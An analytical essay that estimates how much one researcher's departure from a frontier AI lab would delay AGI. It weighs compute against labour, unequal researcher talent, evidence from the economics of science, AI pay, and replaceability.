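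The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes both computing power and people. It simulates progress towards several milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff, which is a lower bar than AGI. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

In 2026 one of the model's developers used its settings, which draw on interviews and surveys, to estimate how much compute and people each contribute to research. Ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, while a hundred times as much coding labour gives only about twice the effort. The developer raised the labour figure to three times to allow for people who do research rather than coding.

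These figures imply an elasticity of 0.40 for compute (10^0.40 is about 2.5). For labour, the elasticity is 0.15 if only coding counts and 0.24 with the allowance for research. In the example of one researcher in 5,000 with four years to go, the delay falls from 63 minutes to 32 or 50 minutes, respectively.

The developer also estimated that compute accounts for about 70 per cent of the yearly growth in research effort. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and the developer expected both growth rates to slow by 2030. Over that range, compute raises research effort by a factor of roughly 1.4 each year and labour by 1.15, so compute contributes about 70 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Labour's 30 per cent share of growth understates its weight, partly because labs add chips faster than staff. Going by the elasticities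 alone, labour has 37 per cent of the combined weight.

### Stopping the growth of compute

The developer then simulated a halt in the growth of computing power, for both experiments and training, using the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. Without a halt, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If growth stops at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, a delay of nine years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, a delay of one year.

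Timing matters this much because a halt stops labs from adding chips but lets them keep the ones they have. Research continues as before at first, but algorithmic progress gradually slows as labs fall further behind the number of chips they would otherwise have had. The developer estimated that algorithmic progress would average about half its normal speed over the first twelve years. Training runs would also stop growing, and their growth would otherwise have supplied about half of all progress, so overall progress would run at about a quarter of its normal speed. By 2029, labs would have two more years' worth of chips and only a little over a year of work left, so a halt then would leave little time for the shortage to build up.

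By the same arithmetic, if every lab froze its number of researchers at the start of 2027 but kept adding chips, research effort would grow at about 70 per cent of its normal rate. Algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 70 per cent of normal and overall progress to 85 per cent, so a three-year wait would become at most three and a half years. This calculation leaves out AI systems that do research, but the result is far enough below nine years that the contrast would hold even with considerable error in the inputs.

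The baseline is out of date, because in early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. With that date, a halt at the start of 2027 would come a year and a half before the milestone, so the delay would probably be closer to one year than to nine.

A resignation removes a person from the existing workforce, so any effect it has starts immediately, unlike that of a halt in compute growth.

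### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

So far, algorithmic progress has been treated as a product of research, separate from the growth of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives reason to think that much of it would not have appeared without larger training runs.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tries to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, replaced individual improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made the small model about eight times as efficient, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 22 times. Adding other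 studies' estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100 times.

The rest seems to come from improvements that become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and the older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. Extrapolating this trend to the size of 2023 training runs gives a gain of about 350 times from the switch to early transformers. A better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data multiplies that gain by 3.7. The team could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

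Their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), so the figures for 2023 extrapolate very far from the results. They ran no experiments on training data, which may explain some of the remaining gap, and their account stops in 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason. The 88 per cent figure is therefore uncertain, but the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team raised or lowered the measured difference between the two networks by a quarter.

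If these findings are broadly right, some of the progress that the delay formula counts as algorithmic comes from computing power. Measured against an LSTM, a modern transformer appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year because labs train it with more compute, without any new discoveries. A researcher's absence would not slow that part. If two-thirds of measured algorithmic progress came about this way, the share that depends on current research would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the one-hour delay would fall to 21 minutes.

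But somebody had to invent the transformer, and growing compute made the invention more valuable every year. If it had come a year later, labs would have spent that year training ever larger models with a much less efficient design. The finding lowers the estimated delay from losing one of the many people who make small improvements and raises it for the few who find something on the transformer's scale.

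Large gains do not always require large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The team that introduced the transformer in 2017 trained its models on one machine with eight chips.

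Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His catalogue suggests that many useful ideas were not held back by a lack of chips. If a lab already has the eight chips an idea needs, a researcher who resigns and frees up a few more does not help colleagues think of it.

Applying this to a frontier lab today has two problems. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each idea. This leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models, which may use most of the computation. The computation required also grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A leading lab owns far more than that, but a lab with thousands of researchers can't give each of them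 that many.

### What researchers expected from more labour

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much faster AI would progress if research labour increased 900-fold while the supply of compute for experiments and training grew as usual. In this scenario, 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought published the interviews in 2025.

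One of the five researchers thought three years of progress would take two, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Another thought 60 years of progress would fit into three, a speed-up of 20 times. The other three gave figures between 3 and 10 times for the next few years, and two of them gave different figures for longer periods. Converted in the same way as before, the lowest answer implies an elasticity of 0.06 and the highest 0.44. Like the forum commenter's guess, these elasticities relate labour to progress as a whole. They imply that the withdrawal of one researcher in 5,000 would cause a delay of between 25 minutes and about three hours.

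Even the lowest answer doesn't show that a departure today would have so little effect. When two inputs are complements, each further increase in one of them helps less, so the average elasticity over a 900-fold increase is much lower than the elasticity at the start. Suppose σ is 0.5 and losing 1 per cent of researchers today would cut progress by 0.33 per cent. Multiplying their number by 900 would then speed progress up by only 1.5 times, which matches the lowest answer. Converting that answer into an average elasticity gives 0.06, less than a fifth of the starting value of 0.33. The AI Futures Model's figure for a hundredfold increase in coders may be too low for the same reason.

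The interviewees also said that small experiments tend to be limited by the time it takes to write the code, and large ones by access to chips. One researcher said fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, uses so little compute that talent limits it more than chips do. On that view, a researcher's departure slows a fine-tuning team more than the departure of someone equally able slows a team with a long queue for large experiments.

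### Choosing which experiments to run

The argument that the remaining staff will use a departed researcher's chips assumes they will use them about as well as the researcher did. The AI Futures Project treats skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results as a separate ability, which it calls research taste. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, while faster coding lets a lab set up experiments sooner.

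Suppose that, in the lab with room for 1,000 experiments, the departing researcher's ten would each have been worth three ordinary ones, and colleagues replace them with ten worth 0.8 each. The lab loses the equivalent of 22 ordinary experiments, about 2.2 per cent of its output, even though all its chips stay in use. Judgement about which experiments to run is more valuable when chips are scarce, because a lab that can try only one idea in ten needs to know which are best.

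A researcher can also free compute for colleagues' experiments by spotting early that a run is failing, or by finding a subtle bug before it spoils a month of results. If this saves 1 per cent of the lab's experiment compute, the lab gains the equivalent of ten experiments a year.

The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much labs would gain from designing experiments better. One said it would make the experimental part of a project 10 to 15 per cent faster, and another said two to five times faster. One thought that choosing experiments close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". If so, good judgement is common at the labs, and one researcher's departure removes little of it. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, which would make choosing them very valuable if only a few people can recognise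 them beforehand. A researcher who expected large gains from running companies better still thought that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that labs already carry out despite bad management. That suggests the best choices are fairly obvious to the people making them.

This is probably the best reason to think that a compute shortage does not make everyone dispensable, but it applies more to senior researchers than to junior ones. A senior researcher who decides how to divide thousands of chips among teams affects the value of many people's experiments. The simple version of the bottleneck argument mostly holds for a junior researcher who carries out somebody else's plan, because that work affects the value of only a few people's experiments.

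### Measuring it inside a lab

All of these estimates come from prices, old papers, models or opinion, because no lab has published a direct measurement. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways to get one. The best would be for a lab to randomly give some teams more staff, some more compute and some both, then compare what they achieve. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and a cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour each team gets instead of the number of people. They also want labs to publish what share of their research budgets they spend on staff, on compute for experiments and on running AI models that help with research.

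The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice of both. The three answers would be enough to estimate most of the inputs to this calculation. For example, a manager might say that progress would be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.5 times with twice the compute, and 1.9 times with both.

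- The first answer gives a labour elasticity of about 0.26, since 2 to the power of 0.26 is 1.2.
- The last one measures duplication. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is about 0.93.
- If the two separate gains simply multiplied, doubling both would give 1.8 times the progress. The manager expects slightly more than that, which means that people and compute are mild complements and σ is a little below 1.

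Managers might answer badly, because few have ever seen their team double without its compute changing as well, and those hoping for more chips have a reason to say that chips are what the team lacks. It would be more useful to someone thinking of leaving to ask managers how much progress they would lose with a tenth fewer researchers and the same number of chips. An answer of 1 per cent would mean an elasticity of about 0.1 and a delay of 21 minutes if one of 5,000 researchers left, while 5 per cent would mean an elasticity of about 0.5 and a delay of an hour and three-quarters.

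## How unequal researchers' contributions are

An average is a poor guide if a few people do most of the important work. In an online debate about whether Anthropic should stop its work, one participant argued that many of the labs' breakthroughs came from a handful of people pursuing a direction that few others liked. The participant thought AI would have developed very differently if just those people had retired, even with everyone else still at work, and gave the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

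### Alec Radford and GPT

Radford was the lead author of the 2018 paper on generative pre-training (the "GP" in GPT), which teaches a network to predict the next word in ordinary text. According to The Boston Globe (2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credits Radford with the initial breakthrough behind ChatGPT and recalls that the company was "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted". *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a reading of the papers that led to GPT, points out that Radford's first paper pursued learning from unlabelled data in late 2015, when nearly everyone in deep learning trained on examples that people had labelled by hand.

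The reply is that someone else would have done it soon afterwards. Another forum participant thought generative pre-training was a natural thing to try with the transformer, which language researchers at Google had already introduced. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* describes the four-author 2018 paper as a polished combination of ideas from two earlier papers. The researchers originally used next-word prediction to learn useful representations of language. They realised only gradually, and partly by accident, that models trained this way could do much more.

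To match GPT, rivals would have had to train a transformer on plain text, notice what else it could do, and persuade a company to pay for much larger versions. Another team might have taken the first step within months but needed years for the last. The participant who gave Radford as an example conceded that someone else might have had the idea a month later, but doubted it.

Even a month is about 730 hours, whereas the absence of an average researcher in the earlier example delays AGI by about one hour. If the field never made up the lost month, Radford's absence would have mattered roughly 700 times as much as the average researcher's. The reply is still a good argument against a delay of years, but it doesn't bring the estimate anywhere near an hour.

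### Adding talent to the calculation

The table multiplies the one-hour estimate by a researcher's output relative to the average, for the same field of 5,000 people.

| Output relative to the average | Share of the field's output | Delay if the person leaves | Most people who could be this productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 per cent | 63 minutes | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.2 per cent | 10.5 hours | 500 |
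| 100 | 2 per cent | 4.4 days | 50 |
| 700 | 14 per cent | 1 month | 7 |

Only a limited number of people can fit the last column, because relative output must average one across the field. Fifty people worth 100 each would account for all the output of a field of 5,000. If there are ten such people, everyone else is worth an average of 0.8, and the delay from losing one of the others falls from 63 minutes to 50. If there are 40, it falls to 13 minutes. So if a few exceptional people drive progress, most resignations delay AGI even less than the average suggests.

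Four days may be too low an estimate of the delay for some exceptional people. The example's labour elasticity of 0.3 makes sense if the person gets through 100 times as much ordinary work, because colleagues can use the freed chips to do some of it. But if the person supplies 2 per cent of all algorithmic progress through ideas that nobody else at the lab has, colleagues can't use the freed chips to replace those ideas, so the whole 2 per cent is lost and the delay is about two weeks.

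Few people know in advance which row of the table they belong in. In a 2016 interview with his old school's magazine, Radford compared joining OpenAI to starting a graduate programme. A student who can't tell how good they will be should use the average, which includes the small chance of becoming exceptional. If ten people in 5,000 are worth 100 each, a random newcomer has a 1 in 500 chance of being one of them, and that chance accounts for about 13 of the 63 minutes. Someone with ten years of results can make a better guess.

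### How far apart scientists are

Scientific output is what economists call heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are frequent enough to make up a large part of the total. Human height isn't heavy-tailed, since even the tallest people are less than twice the average.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) gives figures for about 5,000 scientists at American medical schools, all of whom had written a paper with an eminent colleague. Each scientist's score was the number of papers they published in one year, with more weight given to papers in more influential journals. The median score was 8, the mean was 19 and the highest was 491, or 26 times the mean. Career totals were less unequal, with the highest about 13 times the mean, probably because few people repeat their best year every year.

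If AI researchers differed by the same ratios, losing the median researcher would delay AGI by 26 minutes, and losing the one with the best career record would delay it by about 14 hours. Nobody in the sample scores close to 100 times the mean. However, a paper that changes its field gets no more credit on this measure than any other paper in the same journal, so the scores could miss the contributions people have in mind when they talk about Radford. The sample also leaves out scientists who never worked with anyone eminent, many of whom probably publish little. A researcher worth 100 average ones may exist, but these figures give no reason to think there are many.

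### Scientists who died suddenly

A researcher's high output doesn't prove that their field would make much less progress without them. A leading scientist may have the best equipment and students, and somebody else might have used them nearly as well. To find out what happens without the person, economists look for cases where a field lost a scientist for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

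Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession in the United States. They identified 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They matched the dead scientists' coauthors with similar people whose elite coauthor had not died, then compared how the output of the two groups changed.

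Coauthors of the dead scientists produced 5 to 8 per cent less, after adjusting for journal quality. The drop took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of recovery. It persisted when papers written with the dead scientist were excluded, so it wasn't just the loss of joint projects. Output fell by 12.2 per cent among coauthors whose topics were most similar to the scientist's. Coauthors in the same institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and the scientist's connections to funding bodies made no clear difference. These results suggest that the coauthors lost a source of ideas more than money or introductions.

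The 112 scientists had an average of 47 coauthors each. If each coauthor's output falls by 5 to 8 per cent, the total loss equals the entire output of two to four coauthors. An estimate that counts only a star's own work therefore leaves out a substantial effect, but including it would not raise a researcher's estimated contribution from ten times the average to 100 times.

Coauthors are also only part of a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what the rest of the field did after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They used software that groups medical papers by topic to define each scientist's small subfields, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading figure had survived.

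The dead scientists' collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers, while people who had never worked with the scientists published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, the increase made up for the decrease. Most of the additional work came from outsiders, not from the scientists' established competitors. It drew on more recent research and was disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists found little evidence that the scientists had used their control of funding or journals to keep outsiders away. More likely, outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such prominent figures.

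This suggests that a leading AI researcher could hold back a rival approach, in which case losing that researcher might speed up progress. But the result doesn't show that newcomers fully replaced the stars, because the counts leave out the dead scientists' own papers. The newcomers made up for what the collaborators stopped publishing, but not necessarily for what the stars would have published. Other subfields also lost the work the newcomers would otherwise have done.

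### Dismissals, bombs and laboratory fires

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used the two events to compare the importance of people and facilities. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its facilities (0.05 standard deviations). Departments recovered from the loss of facilities, but the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. These figures can't be converted directly into a labour elasticity, because a standard deviation measures how widely output varies.

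Departments that lost star scientists suffered much more, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other good scientists. The dismissals also hurt students. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of mathematics professors raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. According to *Peer Effects in Science*, another study of the dismissals, the quality of established professors' departments had no effect on their productivity, but the quality of their coauthors had a strong effect.

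The comparison between people and buildings measures what German departments lost. Science as a whole lost less, because many of the scientists they dismissed kept working abroad. Likewise, when a researcher leaves one lab for another, the field loses less than the first lab does.

A more recent study makes facilities look more important than the evidence from the bombing did. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examined about a hundred fires, floods and other disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. Scientists whose laboratories were damaged published 16 per cent less than similar scientists elsewhere, and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. Those who lost things they could buy again recovered within about two years, but those who lost equipment or materials they had developed themselves generally didn't.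 For example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

### From medical schools to AI companies

Most of these economists warn against generalizing too far from their results. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin say their findings may not apply to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that one or a few very large teams make up the whole field. Waldinger, in a summary for the LSE blog, notes that research relies much more on expensive equipment now than it did in the 1930s. A frontier AI lab, with hundreds of researchers and billions of dollars' worth of chips, is more like a particle accelerator project than a medical school laboratory.

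An AI company should be able to absorb the loss of one person more easily than a university can. A professor's specialised equipment is often of little use to anyone else, but a company keeps its code, training data and records of failed experiments when the person who made them leaves. Its managers can also assign someone else to the project right away.

Some of what the person knew will be missing, though. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an account of the contest for AI staff in China, describes the "recipes" that companies hope to acquire when they hire from a rival. A recipe covers choices such as model size and the training data mix, and a lot of it comes from mistakes that nobody wrote down. One recruiter thinks only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining project.

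The people who lead such projects may have more influence than any medical scientist, because a lab commits much of its computing power based on a few decisions about how to train its next model. If 400 of the field's 5,000 researchers had such jobs and accounted for half of its progress, each would contribute as much as about six average researchers, and one departure would delay AGI by between six and seven hours. For one departure to cause a delay of several days, that leader would have to contribute far more than the average leader.

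Newcomers are also less likely to make up for the loss of a researcher in frontier AI. A biologist who moves into a subfield after its leading scientist dies may need only a grant and some laboratory space, but an outsider with a new idea for training frontier models needs an employer with thousands of chips. The researchers best placed to fill the gap already work at a frontier lab, and they would have to drop other work to do it.

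The Chinese company DeepSeek has lost several core developers since the second half of 2025. 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, reports that they went to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance, among others, and that the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model lists nearly 300 authors, including ten core researchers marked as departed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that keeping the team stable is perhaps the company's only real challenge, and that DeepSeek will certainly build AGI if he succeeds.

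DeepSeek still finished V4. The ten may have done most of their work on it before they left, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have been ready sooner if they had stayed. The same article cites an Axios report that low morale and departures contributed to delays to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. Both cases concern one company's progress rather than the whole field's, and most of the people who left these companies seem to have joined or started other AI companies.

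### What labs pay for one person

Pay would be a convenient measure of how unequal researchers' contributions are if it reflected those contributions. Meta made the best-known pay offers in summer 2025, while hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs. Its package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large language models, was worth more than $200 million, according to Fortune (2025). Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million and then accepted about $250 million over four years, according to Asianet Newsable.

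Some of the figures from that summer are unreliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that this was the total pay offered to some new hires and that only a few leadership roles commanded such a premium. Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer* mentions a reported offer of $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a figure Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous".

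These packages are far above what most researchers get, even after the rise in pay that followed. OpenAI's retention bonuses had reached $1.5 million by the start of 2026, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. In China, 华尔街见闻 reports that a few people on each company's model team have packages of more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), while ordinary researchers get 2 to 3 million yuan. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives a much lower figure for elite specialists, 20 million yuan.

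Deitke's package from Meta is worth $62.5 million a year, about 60 times the cost of an average frontier researcher if that cost is $1 million. In the Chinese pyramid, people at the top are paid 30 to 50 times as much as those at the bottom. There are good reasons not to treat pay as a measure of contribution, but if these ratios did measure it, the withdrawal of one of the highest-paid people would delay AGI by one to three days. That is in the same range as the estimate for someone worth 100 average researchers.

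One reason for such high pay is how much labs spend on computing. Meta planned $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, so Deitke's pay for a year is less than 0.1 per cent of it. He would justify his salary by making that spending 0.1 per cent more productive. Using the numbers from the earlier example, a gain of that size across the whole field would bring AGI about four hours closer, and an improvement that only Meta used would do less. The same improvement is worth more money as a lab's budget grows, so pay can rise quickly even if one person's effect on progress stays the same.

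Another reason is that a company also pays to keep a researcher away from its competitors. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁 2026) argues that companies set their offers by what they would lose if a rival got the researcher. For example, suppose two companies compete for $10 billion of annual profit, and the one that employs a certain researcher gets 51 per cent of it. Either company would earn $200 million a year more by employing the researcher than by letting its rival do so. Both could rationally make enormous offers even if the researcher had no effect on when anyone builds AGI.

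Much of the hiring moves people around within the field. 宁 cites a count showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reports two departures announced in one week of June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini project, was going to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic. Because these two exceptional researchers stayed in the field, their moves affect when AGI arrives only through how much more or less they achieve at their new employers.

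Share prices have the same problem. When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, Google's parent, Alphabet, lost more than $180 billion in market value in a day. 刘 and 吕 (2026), in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*, note that Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind on the same day, so investors were reacting to more than one piece of news. They were also judging Alphabet's future profits. Discovery Loop aims to automate scientific research, and Dean's work there could speed up AI progress even if Alphabet's shareholders never benefit.

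Pay can also understate someone's effect on the field, because a company has no reason to pay for benefits that go to its rivals. 华尔街见闻 observes that when people who know a recipe change jobs, their knowledge spreads and raises the standard of the whole industry. OpenAI published the 2018 GPT paper, so every other lab could build on Radford's work without paying him.

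## What happens after someone leaves: replacement, the next job and the public signal

The field loses all of a researcher's contribution only if nobody takes over the work and the researcher does nothing else that affects AI. Both are unlikely, because the lab will try to fill the job and the researcher will probably find another.

### Filling the vacancy

In the example of 5,000 researchers, losing one average researcher delays AGI by 63 minutes. If the lab immediately hires someone from outside the field who is 90 per cent as productive, the delay is a tenth of that, or about six minutes.

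Few labs could fill a specialised job that quickly. Suppose the job stays empty for three months. The replacement then works at half the leaver's speed for six months while learning the code, and at 90 per cent after that. Over four years, the lab loses about ten of the 48 months of work the leaver would have done, which delays AGI by 13 minutes. More than half of that loss comes from the vacancy and the learning period, and the rest from the gap in ability.

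The best replacement may already work at another AI lab, which then has a vacancy to fill. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls this chain of vacancies the "Iteration Effect" in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He criticises analyses that stop at the first replacement.

The delay to the whole field depends on how productive the leaver was compared with the last person in the chain of replacements, who comes from outside the field. If there are five moves, and each person is 90 per cent as productive as the one they replace, the last is 59 per cent as productive as the leaver and the delay is 26 minutes. If a lab somewhere along the chain leaves its vacancy empty, the field is one researcher short and the delay is 63 minutes, even if the first lab found an excellent replacement.

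How often a newcomer enters the field depends on the labour market. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers how many extra jobs appear when one more person looks for work in an industry. In the standard model of supply and demand, the answer is between zero and one. The extra worker lowers pay very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers go elsewhere. Running the same model in reverse gives the number of researchers the field loses when one leaves:

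researchers lost = D / (D + S)

D is how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay, and S is how strongly the number of people willing to do the work responds to pay. If D and S are equal, one departure shrinks the field by half a researcher and delays AGI by about 32 minutes. No employer adjusts its pay because one person leaves, but if a thousand departures would shrink the field by 500, each departure shrinks it by half a researcher on average.

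80,000 Hours expects the figure to be below a half in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other industries, and close to one in highly specialised jobs. Its example of a specialised employer is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has struggled to find people who meet its criteria and probably hires anyone above a threshold rather than filling a fixed number of places. Frontier labs are probably more like GiveWell in the short run, because few people can already run a large pretraining project. Over several years, high pay can attract physicists and software engineers who learn the work, so labs should be able to replace departing researchers more fully.

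The quality of the next candidate also matters. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses a simple simulation to compare the best applicants in pools of different sizes. If ability is normally distributed, the best two applicants in a large pool are only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If it has a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution, the gap between them can grow as more people apply, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain somebody extraordinary. A large number of applicants therefore doesn't prove that the best one is easy to replace. The gap shrinks if the employer often misjudges applicants, as most employers probably do.

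If a lab is hiring a hundred people at once and one declines, it keeps the other 99 and makes an offer to applicant number 101. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two, so people close to the cut-off are easy to replace. But if the best applicant declines, the replacement is still number 101, and the lab loses the whole difference between them.

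Replacement cancels most of the delay when a borderline hire declines a job, but little of it when an exceptional one does. Suppose the replacement, candidate number 101, is half as productive as the average researcher. Someone who is 60 per cent as productive as the average then delays AGI by six minutes by declining. Someone worth ten average researchers delays it by ten hours, compared with ten and a half if nobody filled the place.

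### Replaceability in career advice

Advice on how to do good with a career popularized the idea that only the difference between a worker and their replacement counts. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turns the job down, someone slightly less efficient might save nine, so by taking it she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill uses this to argue that she would usually do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away.

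MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement. The usual defence of taking a capabilities job is the same argument, with AI progress in place of carbon dioxide. However, the nine lives out of ten were only an illustration, and when MacAskill estimates how much good a typical graduate would do in charity work, he assumes that half of that good would happen without them.

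80,000 Hours helped to spread the replaceability argument, but later apologised for sometimes putting it too simply and for using it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Its post *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) accepts that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but argues that nobody knows how much smaller. The employer may find no one else at the same salary, the best candidate may be far better than the next, and whoever takes the job leaves something else undone. In a very harmful job, even half the apparent effect would be a lot of harm. The post adds that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

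80,000 Hours now gives more cautious advice on AI jobs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) recommends some safety, governance and security roles. It advises readers to avoid most others, including research to make models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leadership and structure enough to want the company to succeed. 80,000 Hours also responds to the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. It argues that a job offer is evidence that the recipient is better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. It concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

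That advice makes sense for someone who believes a job is harmful, since they would probably refuse it whether their absence delayed AGI by six minutes or an hour. But an estimate of the delay has to include replacement, which can change the answer tenfold. High salaries are also weaker evidence of a shortage than they appear, because labs pay partly to keep people away from their rivals.

### Where the researcher goes next

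A researcher who moves to a rival lab stays in the field, and the move could easily bring AGI closer, for instance if the new lab has more chips per researcher or lets them pursue an idea that the old lab rejected.

Leaving to start a company can have a much larger effect on when AGI arrives. In 2021, seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a move that 80,000 Hours links to differing views on safety. By summer 2024, 80,000 Hours counted Anthropic among the four leading frontier companies. If seven average researchers had simply stopped working, AGI would be delayed by a little over seven hours, using the example's numbers. A new company that draws 50 additional researchers into the field brings AGI more than two days closer, before counting the chips it buys or the pressure it puts on other labs.

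Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's founding sped up the field on balance. Some of its staff and money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, and AI companies compete for the same limited supply of chips. Carlsmith says that Anthropic made sacrifices to avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. He considers this reluctance genuine, although the company later gave it up. The effect of leaving to found a more careful lab is therefore hard to predict, because founders who mean to hold back may later decide that they have to compete.

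Anthropic isn't the only such case. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which 80,000 Hours lists among the companies that might become industry leaders. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop is a more recent example. The people who can raise billions of dollars are probably also those whose retirement would delay AGI the longest, so their next job matters more than their resignation.

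A capabilities researcher who switches to safety research may still advance capabilities somewhat. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique, but 80,000 Hours says it has arguably sped up AI in general, because models are more useful when they do what people want. In the debate over *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, one commenter estimated that safety researchers had contributed roughly nothing to capabilities in total, except possibly through some work on understanding models' inner workings. Either way, one person's switch to safety should delay AGI nearly as much as leaving AI altogether.

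Other former lab staff go into government or independent research. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* names Jade Leung, OpenAI's former governance lead, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both had worked on governance or policy at OpenAI, so their departures removed little or no capabilities labour, and any effect they have had on when AGI arrives comes from what they did afterwards.

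### Who is left in the lab

A lab can replace someone who leaves with an equally good researcher who doesn't share their worries. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th argues that if everyone who fears AI leaves the leading labs, people who don't fear it will build AGI. The labs would then employ fewer safety researchers. Safety researchers outside the labs would have less access to the best models, and the people building AGI would have little interest in their findings. 307th also expects governments to take the danger less seriously if few prominent AI researchers believe in it.

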